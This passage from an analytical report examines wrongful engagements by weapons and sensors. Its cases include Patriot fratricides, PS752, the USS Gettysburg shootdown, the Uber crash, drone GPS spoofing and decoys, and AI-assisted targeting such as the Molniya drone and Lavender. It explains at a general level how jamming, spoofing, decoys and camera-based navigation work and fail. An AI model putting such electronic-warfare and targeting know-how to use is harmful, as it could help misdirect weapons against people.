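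A rough calculation shows how much the other precautions matter. The coalition air command counted about 41,000 sorties by its aircraft in the main phase of the war. If one in 100 had a dead transponder, a rate assumed for illustration, about 410 friendly flights would have sent no identification signal. Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the invasion, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. If more than about one in 45 of the flights without a signal also matched a missile's flight path, false missile tracks would have outnumbered the nine real ones. Classification criteria broad enough to catch every missile in the world are therefore dangerous when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

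### The F/A-18 and the problem of automatic fire

On 2 April, ten days after the Tornado was lost, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004). This time the system had reported a ballistic missile.

In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes an engagement that nobody intended. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept launchers on standby to reduce the risk of another such error. When a missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending to decide afterwards whether to engage. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The track may have been a false one caused by interference between Patriot radars, and the missiles then homed in on White's aircraft. If this account is right, the crew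 did not realise that keeping the launchers on standby was the last safeguard against firing.

In a third case, a Patriot wrongly tracked another US fighter, whose pilot responded by attacking the radar, according to Fox News. The fighter's equipment had correctly detected that a radar was tracking it, but the pilot was wrong about whose radar it was.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the systems had too much autonomy, that combat identification performed poorly, and that the force couldn't combine the Patriot's radar data with readings from other sensors. The board wanted operators to have a larger role in choosing targets. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, it also called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had found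 the resolve to fix it.

More human control could have saved White if the missiles fired without anyone ordering an engagement. It is less clear that more control would have saved the Tornado, because a crew did decide to engage, relying on the same false symbol that a fully automatic battery would have acted on. A person can correct the software only with information the software lacks or misuses, such as a list of aircraft due back at the base. For the aircraft, the commander of the RAF's Strike Command recommended a two-way IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

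### A misaligned radar near Tehran

Early on 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 a few minutes after it left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and its air-defence units were expecting retaliation, possibly with cruise missiles.

The final report by Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, published in 2021, says the crew of a mobile missile launcher moved it and failed to realign its radar with north. The radar measured distance and speed correctly, but every bearing was wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was approaching the launcher from the southeast, the direction of the airport, but the operator's display showed it coming from the west-southwest, where no airliner should have been.

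According to Iran, the operator classified the aircraft as a threat and tried to report it to his command centre, but the message didn't get through. His orders required approval before firing, but he fired without it and launched a second missile about half a minute later.

The misalignment explains the error in direction but does not fully explain why the operator mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile. The flight was climbing, as airliners do after take-off, whereas a cruise missile near its target flies low. The misalignment would also have displaced every other aircraft on the display, so an operator who compared earlier departures with the airport's known position could have noticed it. A Canadian government forensic team, which had no access to the launcher or its crew, found no evidence that the attack was premeditated. It also criticised Iran for leaving much of the sequence of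 events unexplained and unsupported by evidence. The account of the alignment error therefore depends mainly on statements by Iran, whose forces fired on the aircraft.

### Friendly jets over the Red Sea and Kuwait

The faults that led to the loss of the Tornado recurred in the Red Sea two decades later. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire on it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

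The Navy's investigation, which TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes, found that the crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. Houthi drones and missiles had attacked the group that night, sooner than the crew expected. The ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly during the voyage, but the sailors on duty didn't know it wasn't working. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share positions, had also been unreliable and was down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the group's airborne warning aircraft had problems too. Observers on the *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. When the two jets appeared, the crew's system labelled them "unknown".

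Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Others called for the crew to stop, but the crew ignored or did not hear them.

Investigators judged that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and the Navy relieved him of command. In their view, the equipment faults helped explain the decision but didn't excuse it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a short public summary, attributes the accident to poor cohesion, too little joint training and a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, and doesn't mention the IFF fault. The omission matters because the same defect could have contributed to a similar error on another ship. A Navy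 official told reporters that the software problem affecting IFF was "across the board" and not limited to cruisers. The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the accident.

No comparable account exists yet of the loss of three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* noted that CENTCOM had not said whether the missiles came from the ground or from an aircraft. Many people at first assumed they came from the ground, but the article reported that people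 familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter.

The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays a claim by The Wall Street Journal's sources that a single F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles. One source said that Kuwaiti forces were already tense when their radar detected the American jets, because an Iranian drone had recently killed six US soldiers at a port in Kuwait. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* found the damage to one jet consistent with an air-to-air missile but couldn't confirm the report.

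Three mistakes in a row by the Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot would be hard to explain, because a fighter pilot, unlike a missile battery's crew, can often look at the target. A pilot interviewed for TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* thought that one accidental shot was conceivable but that three were not. Visual identification can fail, however, as it did in 1994, when two US F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people.

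The Aviationist's *F-15E Pilot Downed Over Iran Had Also Survived Kuwaiti Friendly Fire Shootdown* (2026) noted in June that nobody had explained why the Kuwaiti pilot failed to identify the jets before firing. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) said in September that public information still didn't fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the jets as lost to friendly fire without naming the shooter or a cause. No final findings appear to have been published, so it would be premature to count the case as a sensor error, a software error or a pilot's mistake.

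### The satellite alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system gave a false alarm that did not lead to a shot. Its satellites detected missiles rising from the United States by their hot exhaust. That night, sunlight reflecting off high clouds reached a satellite's sensor at an unusual angle. The computer reported one missile launch and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable.

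Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. In later interviews he said that he reported a false alarm even though he wasn't certain. A surprise attack with five missiles made no sense to him, since the United States had more than 1,000 and would face retaliation from any Soviet weapons that survived. He also didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars, which worked on a different principle, detected nothing, although missiles launched from America would have taken several minutes to come into their view.

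Unlike the Patriot crew in Kuwait, Petrov had other evidence to compare with the alarm and knew the system's weaknesses first-hand. His alarm also showed fewer missiles than he would have expected in a real attack, and one showing hundreds might have been harder to dismiss. The Patriot crew's system reported a single anti-radiation missile approaching a radar, which is the kind of attack a crew should expect.

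Petrov's story is less well established than the others because it depends heavily on his memories and those of other Soviet officers, and no published inquiry exists to check them against. Petrov had no authority to launch a strike. Others would have had to believe the warning and order one, so his report removed one cause of a possible nuclear war, and nobody can know how close that war was.

### Two errors by learned models

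As far as public records show, none of the military systems in these cases used a learned model to identify its target. Engineers wrote the rules in Patriot and Aegis by hand. The shootdowns are therefore weak evidence of how often a neural network will be confidently wrong. They are better evidence of how crews act on a label once it is displayed, because a hurried crew with no second source is in much the same position whether a rule or a neural network produced the label. Hand-written rules are also easier to investigate after an accident. The RAF's board could examine the Patriot's classification criteria and find that they were too broad, but a neural network contains no such list of criteria.

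Two civilian accidents did involve learned models. One is the Uber crash that RAND cited, in which a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software kept changing its label for her, which mattered because it predicted an object's path partly from the object's type, as the 2019 report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows.

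| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
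| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in time for the car to stop. But the software erased her tracking history each time it relabelled her, so it repeatedly failed to register that she was steadily crossing the road. It also had no provision for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. When it finally detected the danger, it waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had added to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo simulations cited by the NTSB, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

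The safety driver was the remaining safeguard, but she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and their growing complacency as contributing factors. The car's one-second delay, meant to suppress false alarms, made a fatal miss more likely. The same conflict would arise in reverse for a weapon, because a pause in an engagement allows time to recognize a false target, as might have happened with the Tornado.

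The error in the second case was a false positive. On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert's gun-detection software, which searches security-camera images, flagged him, but he had been holding a bag of crisps. Police arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel and handcuffed him, then searched him and found no weapon.

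People had reviewed the alert at several points. Omnilert said its staff had looked at the image and passed it to the school district. According to the principal's letter to families, the district's security department then reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming there was no gun. The principal, who apparently didn't know about the cancellation, had reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert acknowledged the false positive but said the process had worked as intended, because the software was meant to prompt a rapid human check.

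That check found the error, but the cancellation was sent separately from the alert, and the officers who approached Allen were acting on the alert.

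## Spoofing and decoys observed in war

Accident investigators could often use recordings from a ship or missile battery, but evidence of wartime deception usually comes from wreckage or the claims of one of the armies involved. Those claims may be biased, because an army wants credit for spoofing an enemy drone and would rather blame interference than its own route planning when one of its drones goes astray.

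### Iran's claim to have captured a US drone

In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed stealth drone, deep inside Iranian territory. President Obama later acknowledged that the drone was American. An Iranian engineer who wouldn't give his name said that Iran first jammed the drone's communications link to force it onto autopilot (The Diplomat, 2011). He said Iran then overwhelmed the drone's GPS signal with one of its own, so that the autopilot landed the drone where it calculated its home base to be (*Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, Christian Science Monitor).

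The engineer's account is true only if several difficult things worked. UAS Vision's *Experts Sceptical About Iran’s GPS Hack Claim on RQ-170* notes that the drone's receiver would have had to fall back on the open civilian code when it lost the encrypted military one. Todd Humphreys, whose laboratory in Texas worked on GPS spoofing, said that such drones carry their antennas on top, where signals from the ground reach them poorly, and that some antennas can cancel a false signal. Iran would also have needed to know the drone's position to within metres, according to UAS Vision's *Experts Rubbish Iran’s RQ-170 GPS Hi-jacking Claim*. Experts quoted by Iran Times doubted that Iran's radars could detect a stealth aircraft at all.

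The American denial isn't conclusive either. A senior official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous", but the US government had an obvious interest in denying it and published no technical explanation of the loss. Wired's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) described spoofing as possible, though much harder than Iran suggested. The experts found jamming more plausible, and the drone could also have come down in one piece if it had lost its link and then malfunctioned. Nobody was hurt, and the spoofing remains unconfirmed.

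### Weapons that miss inside Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides better evidence that interference makes weapons miss, because the effect appears across many shots. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, had hit its target 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine began using it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its electronic warfare, the figure was 6 per cent. These figures don't separate jamming from spoofing, and they don't show where the other shells landed or whether any killed people nobody meant to attack.

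Ukraine interferes with Russian drones in turn. On the night of 25 November 2024, its air force counted 188 attacking drones. It said it shot down 76 and lost track of 96, and that five flew towards Belarus. The air force attributes such disappearances largely to electronic warfare, but a drone also disappears from radar if it breaks down, runs out of fuel or flies very low. Interference therefore defeated at most 96 drones whose crash sites were not found, and possibly far fewer.

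### Armed drones that cross a border

Drones that stray into countries at peace receive closer study, because governments there recover the wreckage and have to explain it to the public. In March 2026 Ukraine began large attacks on Russian oil ports near the Baltic states and Finland. Forsal's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość* cites Finnish military figures of about 2,500 drones in one week. ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026) reports that by early December 39 Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace and six had come down in Estonia. Those 39 would be less than 2 per cent of the drones from that one week.

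The table covers four of the most serious incidents of 2026.

| Place and date | What happened | Evidence of interference | People hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auvere, Estonia, 25 March | A Ukrainian drone hit a power station's chimney | Officials suspected it; type not established | None |
| Krāslava, Latvia, 25 March | A drone from Russian airspace exploded | A Latvian officer named it as one of two likely causes | None reported |
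| Rēzekne, Latvia, May | A Ukrainian drone crashed by an oil storage site | Ukraine blamed Russian redirection | None reported |
| Galați, Romania, 29 May | A Russian drone hit an apartment block | One of three explanations officials considered | Two, with minor injuries |

Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) notes that an earlier investigation had traced false and jamming signals in the region to their source. Interference certainly occurs there, but it is much harder to show that it affected a particular drone, or how.

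Jamming alone could have caused the crash. If a drone loses its satellite signals and holds its compass heading, a crosswind of 10 metres per second will push it 36 kilometres sideways in an hour. Auvere is less than 50 kilometres from Ust-Luga, the port that Ukraine was attacking that night. Spoofing could also have caused it. If a false signal places a drone 40 kilometres east of its real position, the autopilot will steer towards a point 40 kilometres west of the target.

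Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia deliberately redirects Ukrainian drones into the Baltic states, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*. In ERR News' *EDF*, Estonian colonel Uku Arold said only that Russia was diverting drones by various means to repel the attacks. The flight path can't settle the dispute, because a transmitter that pushes drones away from a port will send some of them west whether its operators want to hit Estonia or only to protect the port. UNIAN's *Росія тероризує НАТО українськими дронами*, citing The Times, relays a former Latvian defence official's suggestion that Russia may have noticed how much political trouble the strays cause for little effort. That would give Russia a motive, but it isn't evidence that the redirection is deliberate.

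Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, lists human error, technical faults, and electronic or physical air defence as possible causes of the drones straying. He says the surviving drone parts haven't disproved Ukraine's assurance that it never planned routes through Estonia. Nobody could explain why one drone flew over Lithuania and Latvia before entering Estonia on 11 November. In *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, Sytas and Golubkova (2026) counted at least four stray drones in Baltic airspace that night.

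Russia's embassy had called the drone crash in Galați a Ukrainian provocation, and ČT24's *Analýza potvrdila, že dron, který narazil do domu v Rumunsku, je ruský* quotes President Putin as saying that nobody could be sure of the drone's origin without a thorough analysis. Romanian specialists then matched its electronics, engine, fuel and markings to earlier Russian Geran-2 drones, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Romanian investigation confirms Russian origin of Geran-2 drone that fell in Galati*. Investigators can identify the manufacturer from these parts, but not why the drone turned. For that, they would need an intact memory chip with the receiver's measurements, and a good counterfeit signal may look genuine even in those measurements.

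Știrile ProTV's *Cât explozibil ar fi transportat drona care a explodat în Galați* reports that the drone that exploded in Galați left a group attacking Ukrainian river ports and entered Romania six minutes later. Defence ministry sources told the broadcaster that Ukrainian defences might have diverted it, it might have malfunctioned, or Russia might have sent it there deliberately. If Ukrainian interference diverted the drone, a measure meant to protect a port harmed a 14-year-old boy and a 53-year-old woman in another country, much as chaff fired from one ship can send a missile towards another.

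Jamming is easier to infer when the operator loses control of a weapon. In June 2026 a Ukrainian naval drone drifted towards the Romanian port of Constanța. *Constanța drone explosion* (Popescu, 2026) reports Ukraine's statement that Russian electronic warfare had cut its control of the drone. But this was the owner's explanation, and Romania was still waiting for answers to 14 questions more than two weeks later (Romania Insider, *Romania expects Ukraine to explain June 5 naval drone incident*, 2026).

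In most of these cases the force had selected a lawful or at least intended target, and the error came after release, so a better classifier or a more careful commander would have made no difference. A weapon that disarms itself when it can no longer establish its position might help. Ta Nea's *Συναγερμός σε Εσθονία και Λετονία* (2026) reports that a drone that crashed in Finland in March 2026 still carried an unexploded warhead, but doesn't attribute this to a safety device.

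### Warships that were somewhere else

False positions can also enter a database without anyone spoofing a ship's receiver. Large ships use the automatic identification system (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position and course by radio so that other ships can avoid them. Shore stations pick up the broadcasts and pass them to public websites. In Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, Bjorn Bergman describes warship tracks on these sites that the ships hadn't broadcast.

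Bergman began with nine Swedish naval vessels that appeared to be on manoeuvres in February 2021. The Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. He found a pattern in the finer details of the messages, searched the worldwide database for it, and found nearly 100 naval vessels with matching messages between August 2020 and July 2021. For 15 of them he had satellite images taken at the right time and place, and none showed the ship. The same ships did appear in images when their tracks lacked the suspicious pattern.

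Some tracks would have been provocative if they had been real. One placed the destroyer USS *Roosevelt* four nautical miles inside Russian waters near Kaliningrad. Another showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* sailing to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol on 18 and 19 June 2021, while a webcam showed her in port in Odesa. Four days later, *Defender* actually passed through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in her path.

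No navy is known to have acted on the false tracks. They apparently existed only in the data feeds, so a nearby ship would have received no false broadcast, and coastal radar would have shown no ship at the reported position. Navies also know that warships often switch AIS off, so AIS is a poor basis for an attack. The greater risk was that somebody would use a track as a pretext. Bergman suggests that if *Defender* had not broadcast her true position off Crimea, a fabricated track could have shown her closer to shore or manoeuvring aggressively.

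He couldn't establish how the false data got in. One receiver in Poland supposedly picked up a ship more than 300 miles away, several times the normal range, but other false positions came from receivers nearby. Engadget reports that analysts suspected Russia but weren't certain. A naval analyst told Euronews (2021) that the *Defender* track was probably a signal to the crew that somebody was watching them. If so, whoever faked it never expected anyone to believe it for long.

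### Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243

An Azerbaijan Airlines flight encountered both interference and air-defence fire on 25 December 2024, and 38 of the 67 people aboard died. The Embraer 190 was flying from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia. Trend's *Ramzan Kadyrov reiterates condolences over Baku–Grozny aircraft crash* lists the findings of Kazakhstan's preliminary report. The airliner lost its GPS signals in Russian airspace, including over Grozny. Bad weather prevented a landing, and the captain decided to turn back. The cockpit recorder then captured two sounds from outside the aircraft, 24 seconds apart, and all three hydraulic systems failed within about half a minute of the first. The crew reached Kazakhstan but crashed near Aktau.

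Eight minutes after the airliner's main controls failed, an officer told Grozny that Operation Carpet, the Russian procedure for closing airspace to civilian traffic, was under way. An earlier closure might have kept the airliner out of range. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İki yıl önce düşen Azerbaycan uçağına ilişkin yeni görüntüler ortaya çıktı* reports that Russian air defences were operating against Ukrainian drones at the time.

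Kazakhstan's interim report of December 2025 concluded that fragments of a warhead had presumably caused the damage to the airliner, but didn't determine whose warhead it was, according to TRT World's *Kazakhstan interim report cites possible warhead impact in AZAL plane crash*. In October 2025 Putin told Azerbaijan's president that two Russian missiles had exploded near the airliner, and he mentioned technical faults in the air-defence system as well as Ukrainian drones. Russia and Azerbaijan announced a settlement in April 2026, according to Petrova's *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL* (2026). The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* (2026) reported that final conclusions were expected within months of March 2026, but no final report appears to have followed.

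The loss of GPS suggests jamming, and the Azerbaijani agency Report's *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* (2026) describes electronic warfare around the aircraft. If Russia was jamming drones, the interference came from the defender's own side. It may have made the approach harder and kept the airliner near the missile battery longer. It could also have corrupted the airliner's broadcast position, which comes from GPS. But an air-defence radar measures an aircraft's position directly, and nobody has published evidence that the battery's crew relied on the broadcast. Investigators have established that the aircraft lost GPS and that a warhead probably hit it, but they haven't shown that the loss of GPS led to the hit.

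### Dummy launchers and decoy drones

Decoys in Ukraine have deceived both people and sensors. The best-known are wooden copies of HIMARS, a truck-mounted American rocket launcher. In August 2022 a Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that the copies had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within weeks. The figure comes from the side that built the decoys. An American diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed to have destroyed more of the launchers than the United States had supplied. Some of these claims could be honest reports of hits on wooden copies, and others could be propaganda.

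A strike on a dummy counts as a wrongful engagement in this report, but most such strikes only waste a missile, as the defender intends. The harm depends on where the dummy stands, since a missile aimed at a dummy launcher beside an inhabited house can hit the people inside.

Russia also uses decoys in the air, such as the Gerbera, a cheap drone of foam and plywood that can carry a reflector to make it look larger on radar. The Associated Press reported in November 2024, citing a person familiar with the decoys' production, that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones then attacking Ukraine. Mixing decoys with armed drones forces a defender to spread its missiles across both. Suppose that 50 of 100 approaching drones are armed and the defender has 60 interceptors that each destroy one drone. Crews that can't tell the two kinds apart will on average destroy 30 armed drones and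 let 20 through, while crews that can would stop all 50.

An interceptor fired at a decoy can also hurt people on the ground. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones, many of them Gerberas, entered Poland. Belarus said electronic warfare had sent them off course, while Polish leaders called the incursion deliberate. A house in the village of Wyryki was damaged, and a Polish minister later said the evidence pointed to a missile from a Polish fighter. Nobody was injured. The missile was aimed at a real drone, so the damage came from a weapon that missed or failed rather than a false identification.

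Pilots over Galați chose not to shoot down a drone. General Gheorghe Maxim explained that debris could do as much harm as the drone or more, and that they didn't know whether it carried a warhead, which it did. Popescu (2026) reports in *Drone crashes near home in Romania’s Vrancea County* that a drone that hit a walnut tree near a Romanian house in August 2026 had no explosive payload. It may have been a decoy, but the lack of a warhead doesn't prove that.

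### From satellites to cameras

An army whose satellite-guided weapons keep missing has good reason to give them another way to navigate. Inertial sensors alone are not enough for a long flight. An accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the estimated position off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten, because the position error grows with the square of the time. A weapon with a camera can correct this error by comparing images of the ground below with a stored map.

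In a simple version, the software slides the camera image I across the map M and scores the match at each offset u:

C(u) = Σₓ I(x)·M(x + u) / √( Σₓ I(x)² · Σₓ M(x + u)² )

The sums run over the pixels x of the image. The offset with the highest score gives the drone's position. Cruise missiles have used image matching for decades, and cheap processors now let small drones use it too.

Radio transmitters can't jam a drone that finds its position by matching its camera view to a stored map, but changes on the ground can cause a false match. In an invented example, the correct crossroads scores 0.82 against a summer map and a similar one four kilometres away scores 0.58. After a snowfall, the correct one drops to 0.55 and the software picks the other. Shellfire, floods, harvests, darkness and fog can have the same effect. Designers can require a minimum score or a clear lead over the second-best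 match, but the drone will then more often have no position.

Cameras also guide drones during the final approach, when jamming near the target often cuts the operator's link. A tracker then keeps the drone pointed at the target the operator marked. The company Auterion said in July 2025 that it would deliver 33,000 such guidance kits to Ukraine under a Pentagon contract. Some units avoid jamming by controlling drones through a long optical fibre, but the fibre limits the range and can break.

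Satellite-guided and camera-guided weapons fail in different ways. A wooden launcher placed 100 metres from the real one won't divert a weapon flying to fixed coordinates, but a camera-guided weapon may turn towards it. Similarly, the printed patterns and umbrellas that misled trackers in experiments have no effect on a GPS-guided shell. Spoofing tends to shift the positions reported by every receiver in an area, so a commander may notice that all his drones are hitting west of their targets. A tracker's switch from a military lorry to a bus behind it may be an isolated error that happens after the link is lost, when the operator can no longer call off the attack.

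A drone with both systems can compare them and treat a disagreement as a warning, but its designer still has to decide what it should do next. The drone can crash in open country, continue on its inertial sensors, or search the area for something that looks like its target. Searching saves the most missions, but it leaves the drone to choose what to hit.

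## Targets chosen or recommended by AI in war

A Russian drone apparently chose its own target on 6 July 2026 at a fuel station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where it exploded and killed three civilians. Machine-learning models have also reportedly helped armed forces find or rank targets in Gaza, Syria, Somalia and Iran. Blaming a model for a wrongful engagement requires knowing that the force used one, that its output was wrong, and that the output led to the attack. Whether an adversary was deceiving the model is a separate question. The table answers these questions as far as public evidence allows.

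| Case | Did the force use a learned model? | Was its output wrong? | Did the output lead to the attack? | Was an adversary deceiving it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barisha, Syria, 2019 | Yes, according to a journalist's book | It detected a real vehicle | Apparently | No sign of it |
| Somalia, 2017–2019 | In an unknown number of strikes | Unknown | Unknown | No sign of it |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Yes, according to Israeli officers; the army denies it | About one time in ten, according to the officers | Yes, according to the officers | No sign of it |
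| Minab, Iran, 2026 | In the planning software; its part in selecting the school is unclear | Not shown | Not shown | No sign of it |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Very probably | Not shown | It probably guided the end of the flight | No sign of it |

### The fuel station in Zaporizhzhia

The New York Times reported the Zaporizhzhia case in August 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) both summarise its article, so they are not independent sources. The findings come from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage of several Molniya drones, a cheap type that Russia uses for attacks.

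The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals. A pilot who steers by radio needs video from the drone, so the lack of signals suggests that nobody was steering it by radio. A drone steered through an optical fibre would also send no radio signals, but neither summary mentions a fibre in the wreckage.

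Investigators found that the drones contained Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. Ukrainian officials said the one in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted. Experts could therefore view the drone's stored terrain pictures, which it could use to stay on course, and read code that showed which kinds of object it was trained to recognise and attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its products. It denied selling them in Russia but said resellers offer them widely.

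This is good evidence of what the drone could do, but weaker evidence of what it did. Investigators would need a record of its camera images and the model's outputs to learn which object it chose on its last flight, and neither summary mentions one. Meduza also points out that the newspaper's article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Reporters photographed modules from two other drones.

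The operators had reportedly sent the drone to a particular fuel station, where it was to find a final target by itself. Its software had learned to recognise propane tanks. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before it reached its target. The deaths therefore aren't clear evidence of misidentification. The model may have correctly recognised a tank, and the drone may then have steered towards it without a safe path. Nobody has reported that Ukraine spoofed the drone, and spoofing would have been hard if it was navigating by stored pictures.

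It is even doubtful whether this was a wrongful engagement, since Russia sent an armed drone to a fuel station in a city and could expect civilians there.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Earlier cases may have gone unidentified, because an explosion can destroy the computer that would identify them. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine is also testing such drones in occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, and Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

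### Recovered computers and disguised tanks

Before the Molniya, another Russian drone, the V2U, had attracted attention for choosing its own targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said the V2U could search for and select targets using AI. The agency had found a Jetson Orin in that drone too, and thought it probably navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. No public account seems to establish that a V2U picked the wrong target.

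A Jetson Orin in the wreckage doesn't prove that a weapon chooses targets, because the same computer can match images to a map or keep a drone pointed at something its operator has already marked. Until recently, according to Meduza, the Russian and Ukrainian armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to keep drones on marked targets. In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence reported finding an Orin in a new Russian cruise missile. This showed that the missile could carry machine-vision software, but not what the software did. The Zaporizhzhia evidence is stronger because experts could read the code.

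Residents have reportedly tried to disguise gas tanks so that drones will not recognise them. This may be the closest that civilians have come to attacking a learned model in war, though their purpose is to prevent a strike. There appear to be no published results on whether it works. Readable code could help, since anyone who obtains the model can test paint or a wooden screen against it first. But a drone that can't find a tank may look for another one or hit something else nearby, so the disguise could move the harm to a neighbour.

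### Lavender in Gaza

In Gaza, software reportedly chose people from records days or weeks before a strike, whereas a drone has seconds to choose between objects in front of its camera. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that it learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored other Gazans from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

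According to the officers, the army approved widespread use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 per cent were correct. Officers then spent around 20 seconds on each name before authorising an attack, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such link. This isn't an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a male civil servant or a man with a militant's name.

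The 10 per cent figure also depends on what the staff counted as correct. One of Abraham's sources said that the training data included civil defence workers under a loose definition of "Hamas operative". If the staff used an equally loose definition in their check, they would have counted some mistakes as successes. The officers also said that the army changed the score needed for inclusion over time. The error rate was probably higher when that score was lower.

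The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts disagree partly about facts and partly about wording, since a database that also ranks people could fit both descriptions. The model, the sample and the review logs that could settle the dispute are not public. The evidence for Lavender's error rate is testimony, though from several people who say they worked with it.

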